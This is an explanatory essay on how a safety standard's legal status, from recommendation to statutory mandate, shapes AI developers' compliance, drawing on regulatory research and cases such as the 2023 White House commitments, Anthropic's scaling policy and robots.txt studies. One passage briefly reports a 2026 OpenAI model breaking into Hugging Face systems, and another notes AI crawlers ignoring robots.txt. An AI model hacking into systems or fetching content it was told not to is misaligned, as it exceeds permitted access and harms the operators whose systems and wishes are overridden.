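# How the legal status of a safety standard changes whether AI developers comply

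## What legal statuses can a safety standard have?

A safety standard is a written specification of how to build, test or manage something so that it does less harm. Standards exist for toys, car brakes and hospital software, and in the past few years governments and standards bodies have written them for artificial intelligence. A standard does not oblige anyone to follow it unless another document, such as a statute or contract, names it and attaches consequences to departing from it. Those consequences make up the standard's legal status. The same standard can have different statuses in different countries, or two at once in the same country, so it makes sense to ask whether a change of status alone changes what AI developers do.

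### Who writes standards, and what they contain

The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), a set of instructions to US federal agencies, defines a standard broadly. The definition includes rules and guidelines for products, production methods and "related management systems practices", as well as test methods, definitions and labelling. It excludes professional codes of conduct and institutional codes of ethics. It would therefore cover a protocol for testing a language model, but probably not a company's page of AI principles.

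Most standards come from private bodies. ISO and the IEC, two international organisations with national members, jointly publish information technology standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage AI. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, and more than 1,000 experts contribute to their joint AI committee, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, which companies are generally free to ignore. Industry groups also write guidance. Under the circular, a consensus standards body should work in the open, hear appeals and keep any single interest from dominating. The last condition matters because the companies a standard will apply to often help draft it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes European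 standard-setting as a bottom-up process led by industry bodies.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). A legislature can therefore make a whole standard compulsory and still leave its recommendations optional.

Standards also differ in what they require. Some set a measurable result and leave the method open, such as a rule that a car must stop within a certain distance. The circular calls these performance standards. Others prescribe the design, such as the material of the brake pads. Process standards prescribe procedures and records. The manufacturer must look for hazards, write down how it will control them, check whether the controls work and revise them. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, call this type of regulation "management-based"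 and find the same plan-do-check-act cycle in NIST's AI framework.

General AI standards are mostly process standards, for decent reasons. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI systems are too varied, and change too fast, for a regulator to fix one design or one passing score in advance. Bisconti and Galisai add that tolerable error depends on the use, so a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. In their scheme, general standards require risk management, testing and documentation, while separate standards for each sector set the thresholds.

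The drawback of this approach is clear in a requirement such as "test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and record the results", which sets no level of danger at which release must stop. A developer could find that the model gives real help to someone building a weapon, record that result, release the model anyway, and still comply fully.

### Six statuses, from advice to law

The table lists the main statuses in rising order of legal force. Details vary between legal systems, and the entries give the usual position.

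| Status | Whom it binds | What follows from departing from the standard | Who must prove what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | Nobody | Nothing in law; perhaps criticism | Nobody has to prove anything | Usually nobody, sometimes researchers or journalists |
| Required by contract or procurement | The supplier that signed | Lost payment, cancellation, a claim for damages | The buyer must show a breach | The buyer or its auditor; often only the supplier, by self-attestation (its own signed statement) |
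| Rewarded by a safe harbour | Nobody has to follow the standard, but the liability behind it applies anyway | Loss of a defence or of a lighter penalty | The company must show that it followed the standard | A court or regulator, usually after something has gone wrong |
| Presumption of conformity | Nobody has to follow the standard, but the law behind it binds every company in scope | The company must show in some other way that it meets the law | Against a company that followed the standard, the challenger carries the burden | The company or an outside assessor before sale; public authorities afterwards |
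| Incorporated by reference | Everyone whom the citing rule covers | A breach of the law, with fines or orders | Usually the regulator must show the breach | The regulator or a body that it appoints |
| Directly mandatory | Everyone whom the statute or regulation covers | A breach of the law, with fines or orders | Usually the regulator must show the breach | The regulator or a body that it appoints |

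If a government agency has only recommended testing new models, a developer that releases one without running the test has broken no law. It can still say publicly that it supports the recommendation.

Suppose a ministry has copied the requirement into its contract to buy the model. The developer is obliged only to that customer to run the test, and it can sell the untested model to everyone else unless the contract also covers other sales. The ministry can withhold payment or cancel if it learns that the test wasn't run, but it may never see more than a signed statement from the developer.

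Under a safe harbour, the legislature makes developers liable for certain harms but gives a defence to those that followed a named standard, as some US state laws do with NIST frameworks. A developer can legally skip a test that the standard calls for, but it gives up a defence that it may never need. The safe harbour matters mostly after harm has occurred, and perhaps nobody outside the company asks for the test records until there is a lawsuit or an investigation.

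With a presumption of conformity, the law requires a general result, such as adequate assessment of severe risks, and an official listing recognizes following the standard as one way to achieve it. (In the EU, the listing is a citation in the Official Journal.) A developer that ran the test can point to the standard. Anyone who disputes its compliance must show that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is unfit for its purpose, as the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *Public.Resource.Org en Right to Know v Commissie* (2024). A developer that skipped the test may still be within the law. It can use any other specification, even an in-house one, but must document how that specification connects to the legal requirements. In *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, adamleonsmith describes this as a heavier burden of proof.

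When a regulation incorporates a standard by reference, developers must test according to that standard and have no alternative. Skipping the test breaks the regulation. The CJEU's case included an example from EU chemicals law, which limits the nickel that certain products may release and prescribes CEN's standards as the test methods for showing compliance. The law requires the use of those methods, but the legislature did not write the standards that describe them.

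The last status already applies to some developers. The AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models that can perform many different tasks, to evaluate them. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The evaluation clause doesn't set a time for the test, but an explanatory passage, the European Commission's *Recital 114*, calls for evaluation in particular before the model first goes on the market. The clause also requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" without specifying any, so even a directly mandatory duty depends on standards that somebody else has to write.

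This ranking is only approximate. A rule that incorporates a standard has about the same force as a rule that spells out the same duty, though they differ in who wrote the text and who can change it. References to standards also vary in strength. *Strength of reference*, from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), distinguishes an exclusive reference, which makes the standard the only way to meet a technical regulation, from an indicative one, which makes it one way among others. An indicative reference works much like a presumption of conformity, even though the regulation names the standard.

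A standard's place in the ranking also doesn't determine how closely anyone checks compliance. Conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product or company meets the requirements, ranges from a supplier's own declaration to laboratory testing and outside certification. The circular states no preference among these and lets agencies choose. A contract that requires inspection could easily have more effect than a statute that only requires a company to file a form.

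### What a study can measure

Claims that companies "comply" with a standard can rest on very different observations. For the testing requirement there are four levels:

1. Stated adoption. The developer says that it tests its models, in a public pledge, on its website or in answer to a survey.
2. Documents. There is a testing policy, a report with results, or a certificate.
3. Observed practice. Someone outside the company watched the test, repeated it, or saw logs showing that it took place before release and covered what it should have covered.
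4. Outcomes. Fewer people come to harm through the capabilities in question.

Paper compliance is the gap between the second level and the third, where a company has documents, policies or certificates that satisfy the requirement but does not follow the practice they describe. In real practice, the company carries out the required activity in a way that an outsider could observe or test. Process standards are especially open to paper compliance because they require records, and a record such as a risk register is easier to produce at a desk than a result such as a braking distance.

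Much of the research on AI developers relies only on documents, since these are what outsiders can get. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a careful example, turned eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. A zero means that the search found no public document good enough to show that the company had done what it promised. The average score for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%. The scores are good evidence about disclosure but weak evidence about security. Some companies may have neglected security, while others may have protected their weights well and kept quiet about it, a possibility that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A company can also publish a fine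 description of a practice that it barely follows.

Data on outcomes would be stronger evidence than observed practice, and some researchers have measured the outcomes of process rules in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite two such studies. Bennear (2007) found lower toxic pollution in US states that required factories to write pollution-prevention plans, and Minor and Parrett (2017) found less foodborne illness after food-safety planning became compulsory. Requirements to plan and keep records can evidently improve outcomes. How far this applies to AI is unclear. Toxic releases and food poisoning are common enough to count, but tests for dangerous capabilities aim at rare, severe events, and a year would probably pass without a catastrophe whether or not the tests were any good. For AI developers, observed practice is likely to be the best evidence available for some time.

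### When the label misleads

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from "technical regulations", which are mandatory, as *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* explains. For companies, the distinction is often less clear.

The CJEU's case concerned four standards from the same European body, three on toy safety and one on nickel. Under EU law, compliance with harmonised standards, those written at the Commission's request to support EU legislation, is not compulsory. But the court called the nickel standard "manifestly mandatory" because the chemicals regulation prescribed it, which a reader could not have learned from the standard alone. Even when a harmonised standard is optional, the court observed, administrative trouble and extra cost may make any other route "difficult, or even impossible" for a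 company. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* quotes a similar judgement by Gornet and Maxwell (2024), that the presumption of conformity makes every other means of compliance "more costly and time-consuming". A small developer without a legal department may therefore have no practical alternative to following a voluntary standard of this kind.

Purchasing and technical compatibility can have the same effect without any law. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2023), the joint committee for information technology standards, describes standards that a government's legislation never cites but its own business and IT systems in effect require. A supplier that wants to work with those systems has little choice but to follow the standards. One example is ISO/IEC 10646, the character set that lets computers exchange text in different scripts.

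Binding rules can also constrain companies less than their legal status suggests. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but amendments in 2026 postponed its requirements for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI tied to regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026). A study that counted those requirements as mandatory in 2026 would be measuring companies' preparation for a duty that did not yet apply to them. Even when a duty applies, the company may be left to check its own compliance. Bisconti and Galisai note that the EU's routes for proving conformity range from full quality assurance with outside involvement to internal control, in which the provider assesses itself. If no authority checks that assessment later, outsiders may be left with a document the company wrote about itself, much as they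 would be under a recommended standard.

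## Why would legal status change what a company does?

A company can ignore a safety standard, write the documents without doing the work they describe, or do the work. If it cares only about money, it will choose whichever option it expects to cost least. Legal status can change that choice because it changes some of those costs.

### A toy model

Take a developer deciding whether to test a new model for dangerous capabilities. Let L be its loss if someone catches it falling short, through a fine, cancelled contracts or bad press. Let p be the chance that someone catches it if it does nothing at all, and q the chance that a check can tell paper compliance from real practice. Cp is the cost of producing the paper and Cg the cost of real testing. The expected costs are then:

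- Ignoring the standard: p × L
- Paper compliance: Cp + q × L
- Real practice: Cg

The figures below are purely illustrative, in millions of dollars, with Cp at 0.5 and Cg at 5.

| Situation | p | L | q | Ignoring | Paper | Practice | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 0.2 | 0.5 | any | 0.1 | 0.5 to 1 | 5 | Ignoring |
| Mandatory, checks of documents only | 0.6 | 20 | 0.05 | 12 | 1.5 | 5 | Paper |
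| Mandatory, tests of practice | 0.6 | 20 | 0.4 | 12 | 8.5 | 5 | Practice |

Making the standard mandatory stops developers from ignoring it, but if checks are weak, they will only produce the paperwork and skip the real testing. Empty paperwork costs Cp plus an expected loss of q × L, where q is the chance that a check exposes it and L is the loss if that happens. Real testing costs Cg. The two options cost the same when q = (Cg − Cp) / L = 4.5 / 20 = 0.225, so real testing is cheaper only if checks expose empty paperwork more than 22.5% of the time.

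A change in legal status raises L, the loss a company faces if it is caught. It often also raises p, the chance of being caught ignoring the standard, since a regulator may now ask whether the file exists. Only verification raises q, the chance of being caught producing paperwork without real testing. A large enough penalty could in principle make up for poor checks, because a higher L lowers the q needed to make real testing the cheapest option. But with p at 0.6 and q at 0.05, paperwork without real testing is the cheapest option for any loss between about 0.9 million and 90 million dollars. Good checks don't work either if the loss is too small. When the standard is only recommended, ignoring it would be fifty times cheaper than real testing even with a perfect check.

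The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the company is a single decision-maker weighing gains and losses, that it gains nothing from being safe, and that it can't influence q, which is fixed.

### When companies have reason not to look

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) allow for the possibility that safety can be profitable. In their model, a company first decides whether to pay to study its hazards and draw up a plan. It learns whether carrying out the plan would be profitable only after planning. The regulator can penalise a failure to plan, a failure to carry out the plan, or both.

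A voluntary standard is enough when planning and implementation are both worth the cost to the company. If planning doesn't look worthwhile in advance, but the company would benefit from carrying out the plan once it had one, a planning mandate is enough. Massachusetts relied on this reasoning in a law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to follow the plan. About 80% of facilities in a 1997 survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure is self-reported and could include facilities that did very little, but it suggests that a requirement only to plan can change practice when the change is already in the company's interest.

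Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case neither step pays, so the regulator has to enforce both. They give the example of food processing, where contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant, so a plant doesn't bear the full cost of its carelessness.

Some companies would willingly plan but would lose money by implementing what they find. Forcing such a company to implement its findings can discourage it from planning at all. Suppose that planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a saving of $1 million. Its expected value is $100,000, and the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning uncovers a fix that helps only the public, on which the regulator would make the company spend $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the company prefers not to plan. Similarly, an AI developer might avoid a capability test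 if a bad result would oblige it to delay a release. A rule requiring that delay probably needs a second rule requiring the developer to run the test, and someone able to judge whether it tested seriously.

Finding that somebody is hard. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation, the approach behind most general AI standards, when companies differ too much for one technical fix to suit them all and the regulator can't easily measure the harm. They concede that the same conditions also make it hard for government to tell good management from bad. In the toy model's terms, process standards tend to be used in sectors where q starts low.

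Their evidence from American food safety shows how low it can be. Rules introduced in the late 1990s made processors identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits at each point and keep records. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year, usually on a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, and generally lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, nearly all because the hazard analysis was incomplete, which the daily inspectors had apparently missed.

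Salmonella in the department's samples still fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from seven bacteria under federal surveillance fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. As Coglianese and Lazer point out, these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. The department was also testing meat directly against limits for Salmonella and E. coli, so the planning rules can't be credited with the whole decline. Still, the figures are evidence against a strict division between compliance on paper and compliance in practice. A plant with a deficient hazard analysis may well be controlling some hazards that it used to neglect.

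### Paper compliance without a decision to cheat

In the toy model, paper compliance looks like a calculated deception. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave a less cynical explanation. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, policies and official goals) from its day-to-day work. Organisations adopt many of these structures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. The structures bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work.

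General rules often fit particular jobs badly, so a manager who enforced every policy strictly would delay the work and create a record of where the rules don't fit. Organisations therefore let daily work diverge from policy, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The policy remains official, staff work things out informally, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Inspection threatens this arrangement, so organisations keep it rare or make it ceremonial, and outsiders often go along with that. Meyer and Rowan insist that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent" and may even be what gets people to do their best under unworkable rules.

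The drift goes further when outsiders have trouble judging the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder for them to see how well a school teaches, so they rely on credentials. Meyer and Rowan group research and development units with schools, and an AI developer's safety team seems to belong there too. Outsiders can count its staff and read its reports, but they can't easily tell whether its tests would have caught a dangerous capability.

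If this account is right, the toy model needs two corrections. First, companies will write some safety documents even when L is close to zero, because investors, customers and recruits expect a safety policy. Second, a company partly controls q, because it can arrange its work so that checks reveal little. The article is theoretical, though, and uses examples and propositions rather than measurements, so it doesn't show how common decoupling is.

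### Courts that accept the paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied similar ideas to law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. According to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, employers were left to work out what the term meant and how to measure their own compliance. They responded with equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies, many of which were symbolic. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reviews research in which employers set up such offices but gave them no real authority to change discriminatory decisions.

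The courts then began to treat the structures as evidence. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned an employer's structures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them. A judge who deferred inferred that there was no discrimination without examining whether the structures worked. Deference increased over the period, and was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent.

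Using the same data, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred. Some of that association may be reverse causation, since a judge who already believes the employer will be readier to cite its grievance procedure. The rise in deference is still worrying, because over 35 years judges became more willing to accept the existence of a procedure as a sign of compliance. In effect, q fell even though the Act remained binding throughout.

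AI law could easily develop the same way. Its duties are often vague, severe risks are hard to observe, and developers are writing the first versions of compliance practices. A court deciding whether a developer took adequate care may treat a long safety policy as strong evidence that it did.

Employment law also has examples of pressure that worked. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which agreements with the government that set goals and timetables raised the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin found that government compliance reviews had more capacity than lawsuits to produce lasting change, though the reviews' effect depended on the regulatory climate. Both results suggest that employers respond when somebody holds them to specific changes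 in practice.

### Can a mandate make willing companies do less?

Some companies do safety work because their staff believe in it. The crowding-out argument is that orders and policing can weaken that motive, so that a mandate makes willing effort grudging. Both of the older works contain parts of this argument. Coglianese and Lazer expect managers to see rules written by their own organisation as more reasonable and to comply with them better. Meyer and Rowan observe that inspection implies distrust and lowers morale.

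The toy model can include crowding out. Suppose that real testing costs 5 million dollars and a developer values it at 5 million for its own sake. Under a recommended standard, the net cost is zero, so the developer tests. Then a mandate is introduced under which the regulator checks only documents. Testing becomes a chore for the legal department, and its value to the developer drops to 3 million. Real testing now has a net cost of 2 million, compared with 1.5 million for paper compliance, so the developer stops testing. If the regulator tests practice instead, paper compliance costs 8.5 million, and the developer keeps testing even if it no longer values testing for its own sake. Crowding out is therefore a much more serious objection to a mandate with weak checks than to one with good checks.

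*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when facilities' commitments to regulate themselves led to better compliance practices and outcomes, using data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

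The same two researchers reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper on a self-policing programme run by the Environmental Protection Agency. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), they found that facilities that joined had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence for this was strong among facilities with clean records, but they found none among those with worse records.

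Neither study is an experiment, because facilities chose whether to commit and regulators chose which facilities to watch and threaten. The surveillance result is the more convincing of the two main findings. Regulators presumably watch the facilities they distrust, which should make closely watched facilities look worse, but Short and Toffel found the opposite. The result on threats fits the crowding-out argument, but it could also arise because threatened facilities sign commitments just to placate the regulator. Under either explanation, a commitment made under threat is a less reliable sign of compliance than a voluntary one.

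These findings do not show that being watched is enough to make AI developers keep voluntary promises. The Clean Air Act bound all of these facilities throughout, so an enforceable law backed their self-regulation, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence. Many voluntary AI commitments have no such law behind them. Watching may still help a little. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short describes activists as "another source of surveillance", a role that journalists and outside researchers can play for AI. Rewarding self-regulation with less scrutiny could backfire, because scrutiny seems to be part of what makes companies keep such promises. Regulators did reduce their scrutiny of self-policing facilities in the earlier study.

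### What to expect from each status

Under a recommended standard, most large developers would probably publish a safety policy, because writing one takes little effort and people expect it. Uptake of more demanding safety work would likely be uneven. It would probably be more common at companies with their own commercial or moral reasons for doing it, and for measures that outsiders can see.

A developer that breaches a contract risks losing roughly what that customer is worth, so large buyers should get more compliance than small ones. When developers attest to their own compliance, the probability that a breach is detected (q) is close to zero, so they should sign commitments much more often than they follow them. Inspection by the buyer should narrow that gap.

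A safe harbour should give companies a weaker incentive to comply, since they may never need the defence, and it will appeal most to those that already nearly meet the standard. Its effect on what companies do depends on the courts. If judges treat a developer's risk framework as they treated grievance procedures, having the framework on file will be enough to qualify for the defence.

A presumption of conformity should lead companies to adopt the same listed standard, but not necessarily to do more safety work than the underlying law already required. Whether they follow the standard in practice will depend on who assesses them and how.

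If the law incorporates a standard by reference or mandates it directly, the number of companies that ignore it outright should fall quickly, and nearly all should produce the required documents. Their practices should change later, and more for some measures than for others. Coglianese and Lazer note that an occasional visit is enough to confirm that a plant has installed refrigeration equipment, whereas checking routine cleaning may need an almost constant presence. By the same logic, a mandate should do more to get developers to install secure hardware than to make their staff read test results carefully. An incorporated standard with measurable requirements should also leave less room for symbolic compliance than a broad statutory duty, because companies have less to define for themselves.

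If the crowding-out argument is right, a mandate that is checked only on paper should lead companies that were already doing the safety work to do less of it. Small improvements at other companies could hide that decline in an industry average, so a fair test needs a record of what those companies did before the rule.

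## Do AI developers keep to standards and commitments that are only voluntary?

AI developers mostly keep the parts of their voluntary commitments that cost little, that customers can see, or that they would probably have done anyway. They keep the expensive parts less consistently, and outsiders often can't tell whether they have kept them. The best-documented case is a set of promises that the Biden White House obtained in 2023.

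### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple the following July. Among other things, the companies agreed to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), protect model weights and report what the models can do. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024, so the results describe the industry as it was two years ago.

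The average score was just over half. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages varied a great deal between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
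| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for weight security, 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but weight security ranks last either way. The figures differ because Palantir scores zero in the abstract's figures but gets full marks in the results table.

Some of the high scores took little effort. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they also do in advertising. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum on shared standards because they belonged to a consortium run by NIST. Companies that made no audio or image models received full credit for marking such content. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the group that writes the main technical standard for marking content. Companies seem willing to follow a voluntary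 standard that they helped to write.

The low scores are harder to interpret. A company that scored zero on weight security may have measures it didn't disclose. But rewards for reporting flaws only work if outsiders know about them, so the eight companies that scored zero on that commitment most likely had no suitable programme.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The July 2023 signers averaged 69%, and the September signers averaged 45%. These two comparisons largely overlap because all six forum members signed in July. The only other July signer, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early doesn't seem to have helped by itself.

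Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. That seems right, because the forum's members were mostly large developers of advanced models, and the White House had written its commitments with such models in mind. Salesforce and Adobe had less reason to run a programme against theft of model weights. The forum also published technical guidance that may have helped its members. Membership was also the main way to earn the point for sharing information about risks, but that indicator is worth only about 3 percentage points, far too little to explain a gap of 34 points.

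Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the 480 scores, largely because the commitments were vague, and settled the rest by discussion. They also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

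The larger problem is that nobody scored the companies before they signed. A company that was red-teaming its models in 2022 and kept doing so would get the same credit as one that started because of the pledge. The study can therefore show which companies disclosed practices that matched their promises, but not whether the promises changed anything.

Developers with good disclosure can also have poor practices. OpenAI had full marks for red-teaming in its 2024 score, but in 2026 one of its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier and had rushed model testing without adequate security checks. This happened well after the scoring period, so it doesn't prove the score wrong, but anyone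 who took the score as a forecast of careful testing would have been misled.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. About half of them had signed the White House commitments, and the newcomers included Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu. All 16 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework describes how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. This promise is easier to check than most of the White House ones because it had a deadline and required a public document.

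About ten of the 16 met the deadline, going by the list of published frameworks kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. That count includes xAI, which published only a draft. xAI said it would finish the framework within three months, but it missed that date too, with no legal penalty, and published a final version in August 2025.

Most of the large developers have published safety frameworks, but outside reviewers have given the contents low scores. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Few frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept, or at what level of capability it would stop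 development.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by an international panel of experts, counted 12 companies that had published or updated frameworks during 2025. Companies have evidently kept publishing frameworks since the summit that prompted them to start. But both assessments cover what companies published, not whether they followed it. Some laws now hold developers to what they have published, which could also make companies more cautious about what they write down.

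### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can rewrite its own voluntary commitment, which it cannot do with a statute. In the best-known commitment of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of capability until it had safeguards to match, even if that meant pausing. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

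Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that no one would benefit if the company stopped training models while its competitors pressed ahead. In its new policy, Anthropic likewise argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also committed to publishing regular risk reports. METR has since reviewed several of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

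METR's Chris Painter, who had seen a draft of the policy, told *TIME* he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. A more basic objection is that competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage. If that disadvantage is a good enough reason to withdraw the promise, outsiders should not have relied on it much.

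Anthropic's argument may still be correct. In the toy model's terms, real compliance had become enormously damaging to the company, while abandoning the promise led to some bad press and unhappy staff. A pause that binds every competitor would do each of them much less relative harm, but no company can arrange that by itself. The episode is therefore decent evidence that voluntary status doesn't suit measures that put a company at a serious disadvantage. A compliance score probably wouldn't reflect it, because a company can't breach a commitment it has withdrawn.

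### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Outsiders can observe whether AI developers comply with one voluntary standard, robots.txt. This is a text file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs, called crawlers, may or may not fetch. AI developers use crawlers to collect training data and to look things up for users. The convention dates from the 1990s, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a formal standard in 2022. A crawler that ignores the file can still fetch the page, but the website's logs record the visit.

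In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) used their university's web logs to track 130 crawlers that identified themselves. Over 40 days, they tightened the restrictions in the robots.txt file in stages. Crawlers complied less as the restrictions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Because the same crawlers faced different rules on the same sites, the experiment is much better evidence of how crawlers behave than a company's statement that it respects robots.txt.

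*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that most AI crawlers run by large companies obeyed robots.txt, but most crawlers serving AI assistants did not. Some operators argue that fetching a page at a user's request isn't really crawling, so the standard doesn't apply. This interpretation is convenient for them but not absurd, since a person's browser doesn't check robots.txt either. Because the standard is voluntary, companies can settle such questions in their own favour.

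Both results probably make the industry look more compliant than it is. Researchers can easily attribute a visit only if the crawler is labeled with its real name, and an operator that intends to break the rules has a reason to disguise its crawler as an ordinary browser.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Certification adds an outside check to a voluntary process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. To become certified, a company decides which products and activities the certificate will cover and hires a certification body to audit them. The auditors read policies, interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems as the standard requires. They return for shorter audits between renewals.

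Anthropic announced an ISO certificate in January 2025. Amazon Web Services had announced one a few weeks earlier for four of its AI services, and Microsoft and Google Cloud also hold certificates for particular products. Business customers often ask suppliers for ISO certificates, so developers have a commercial reason, largely unrelated to catastrophic risk, to get one.

The certificate is better evidence than a company's own policy page, because an outsider has looked for signs that staff follow the procedures. It is much weaker evidence about the model, because the standard sets no maximum level of dangerous capability and the auditors don't test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The certificate's scope matters more than its existence, since a certificate for a cloud service may not cover the team that trains the company's most capable models.

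### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

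- internal controls to monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The Accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The task force that oversees it has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

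The original text of the pledges set no dates, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

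The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company apparently writes its own minimum standards, so it could meet the deadline with very low ones. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the dated commitments requires the company to publish what the auditor finds.

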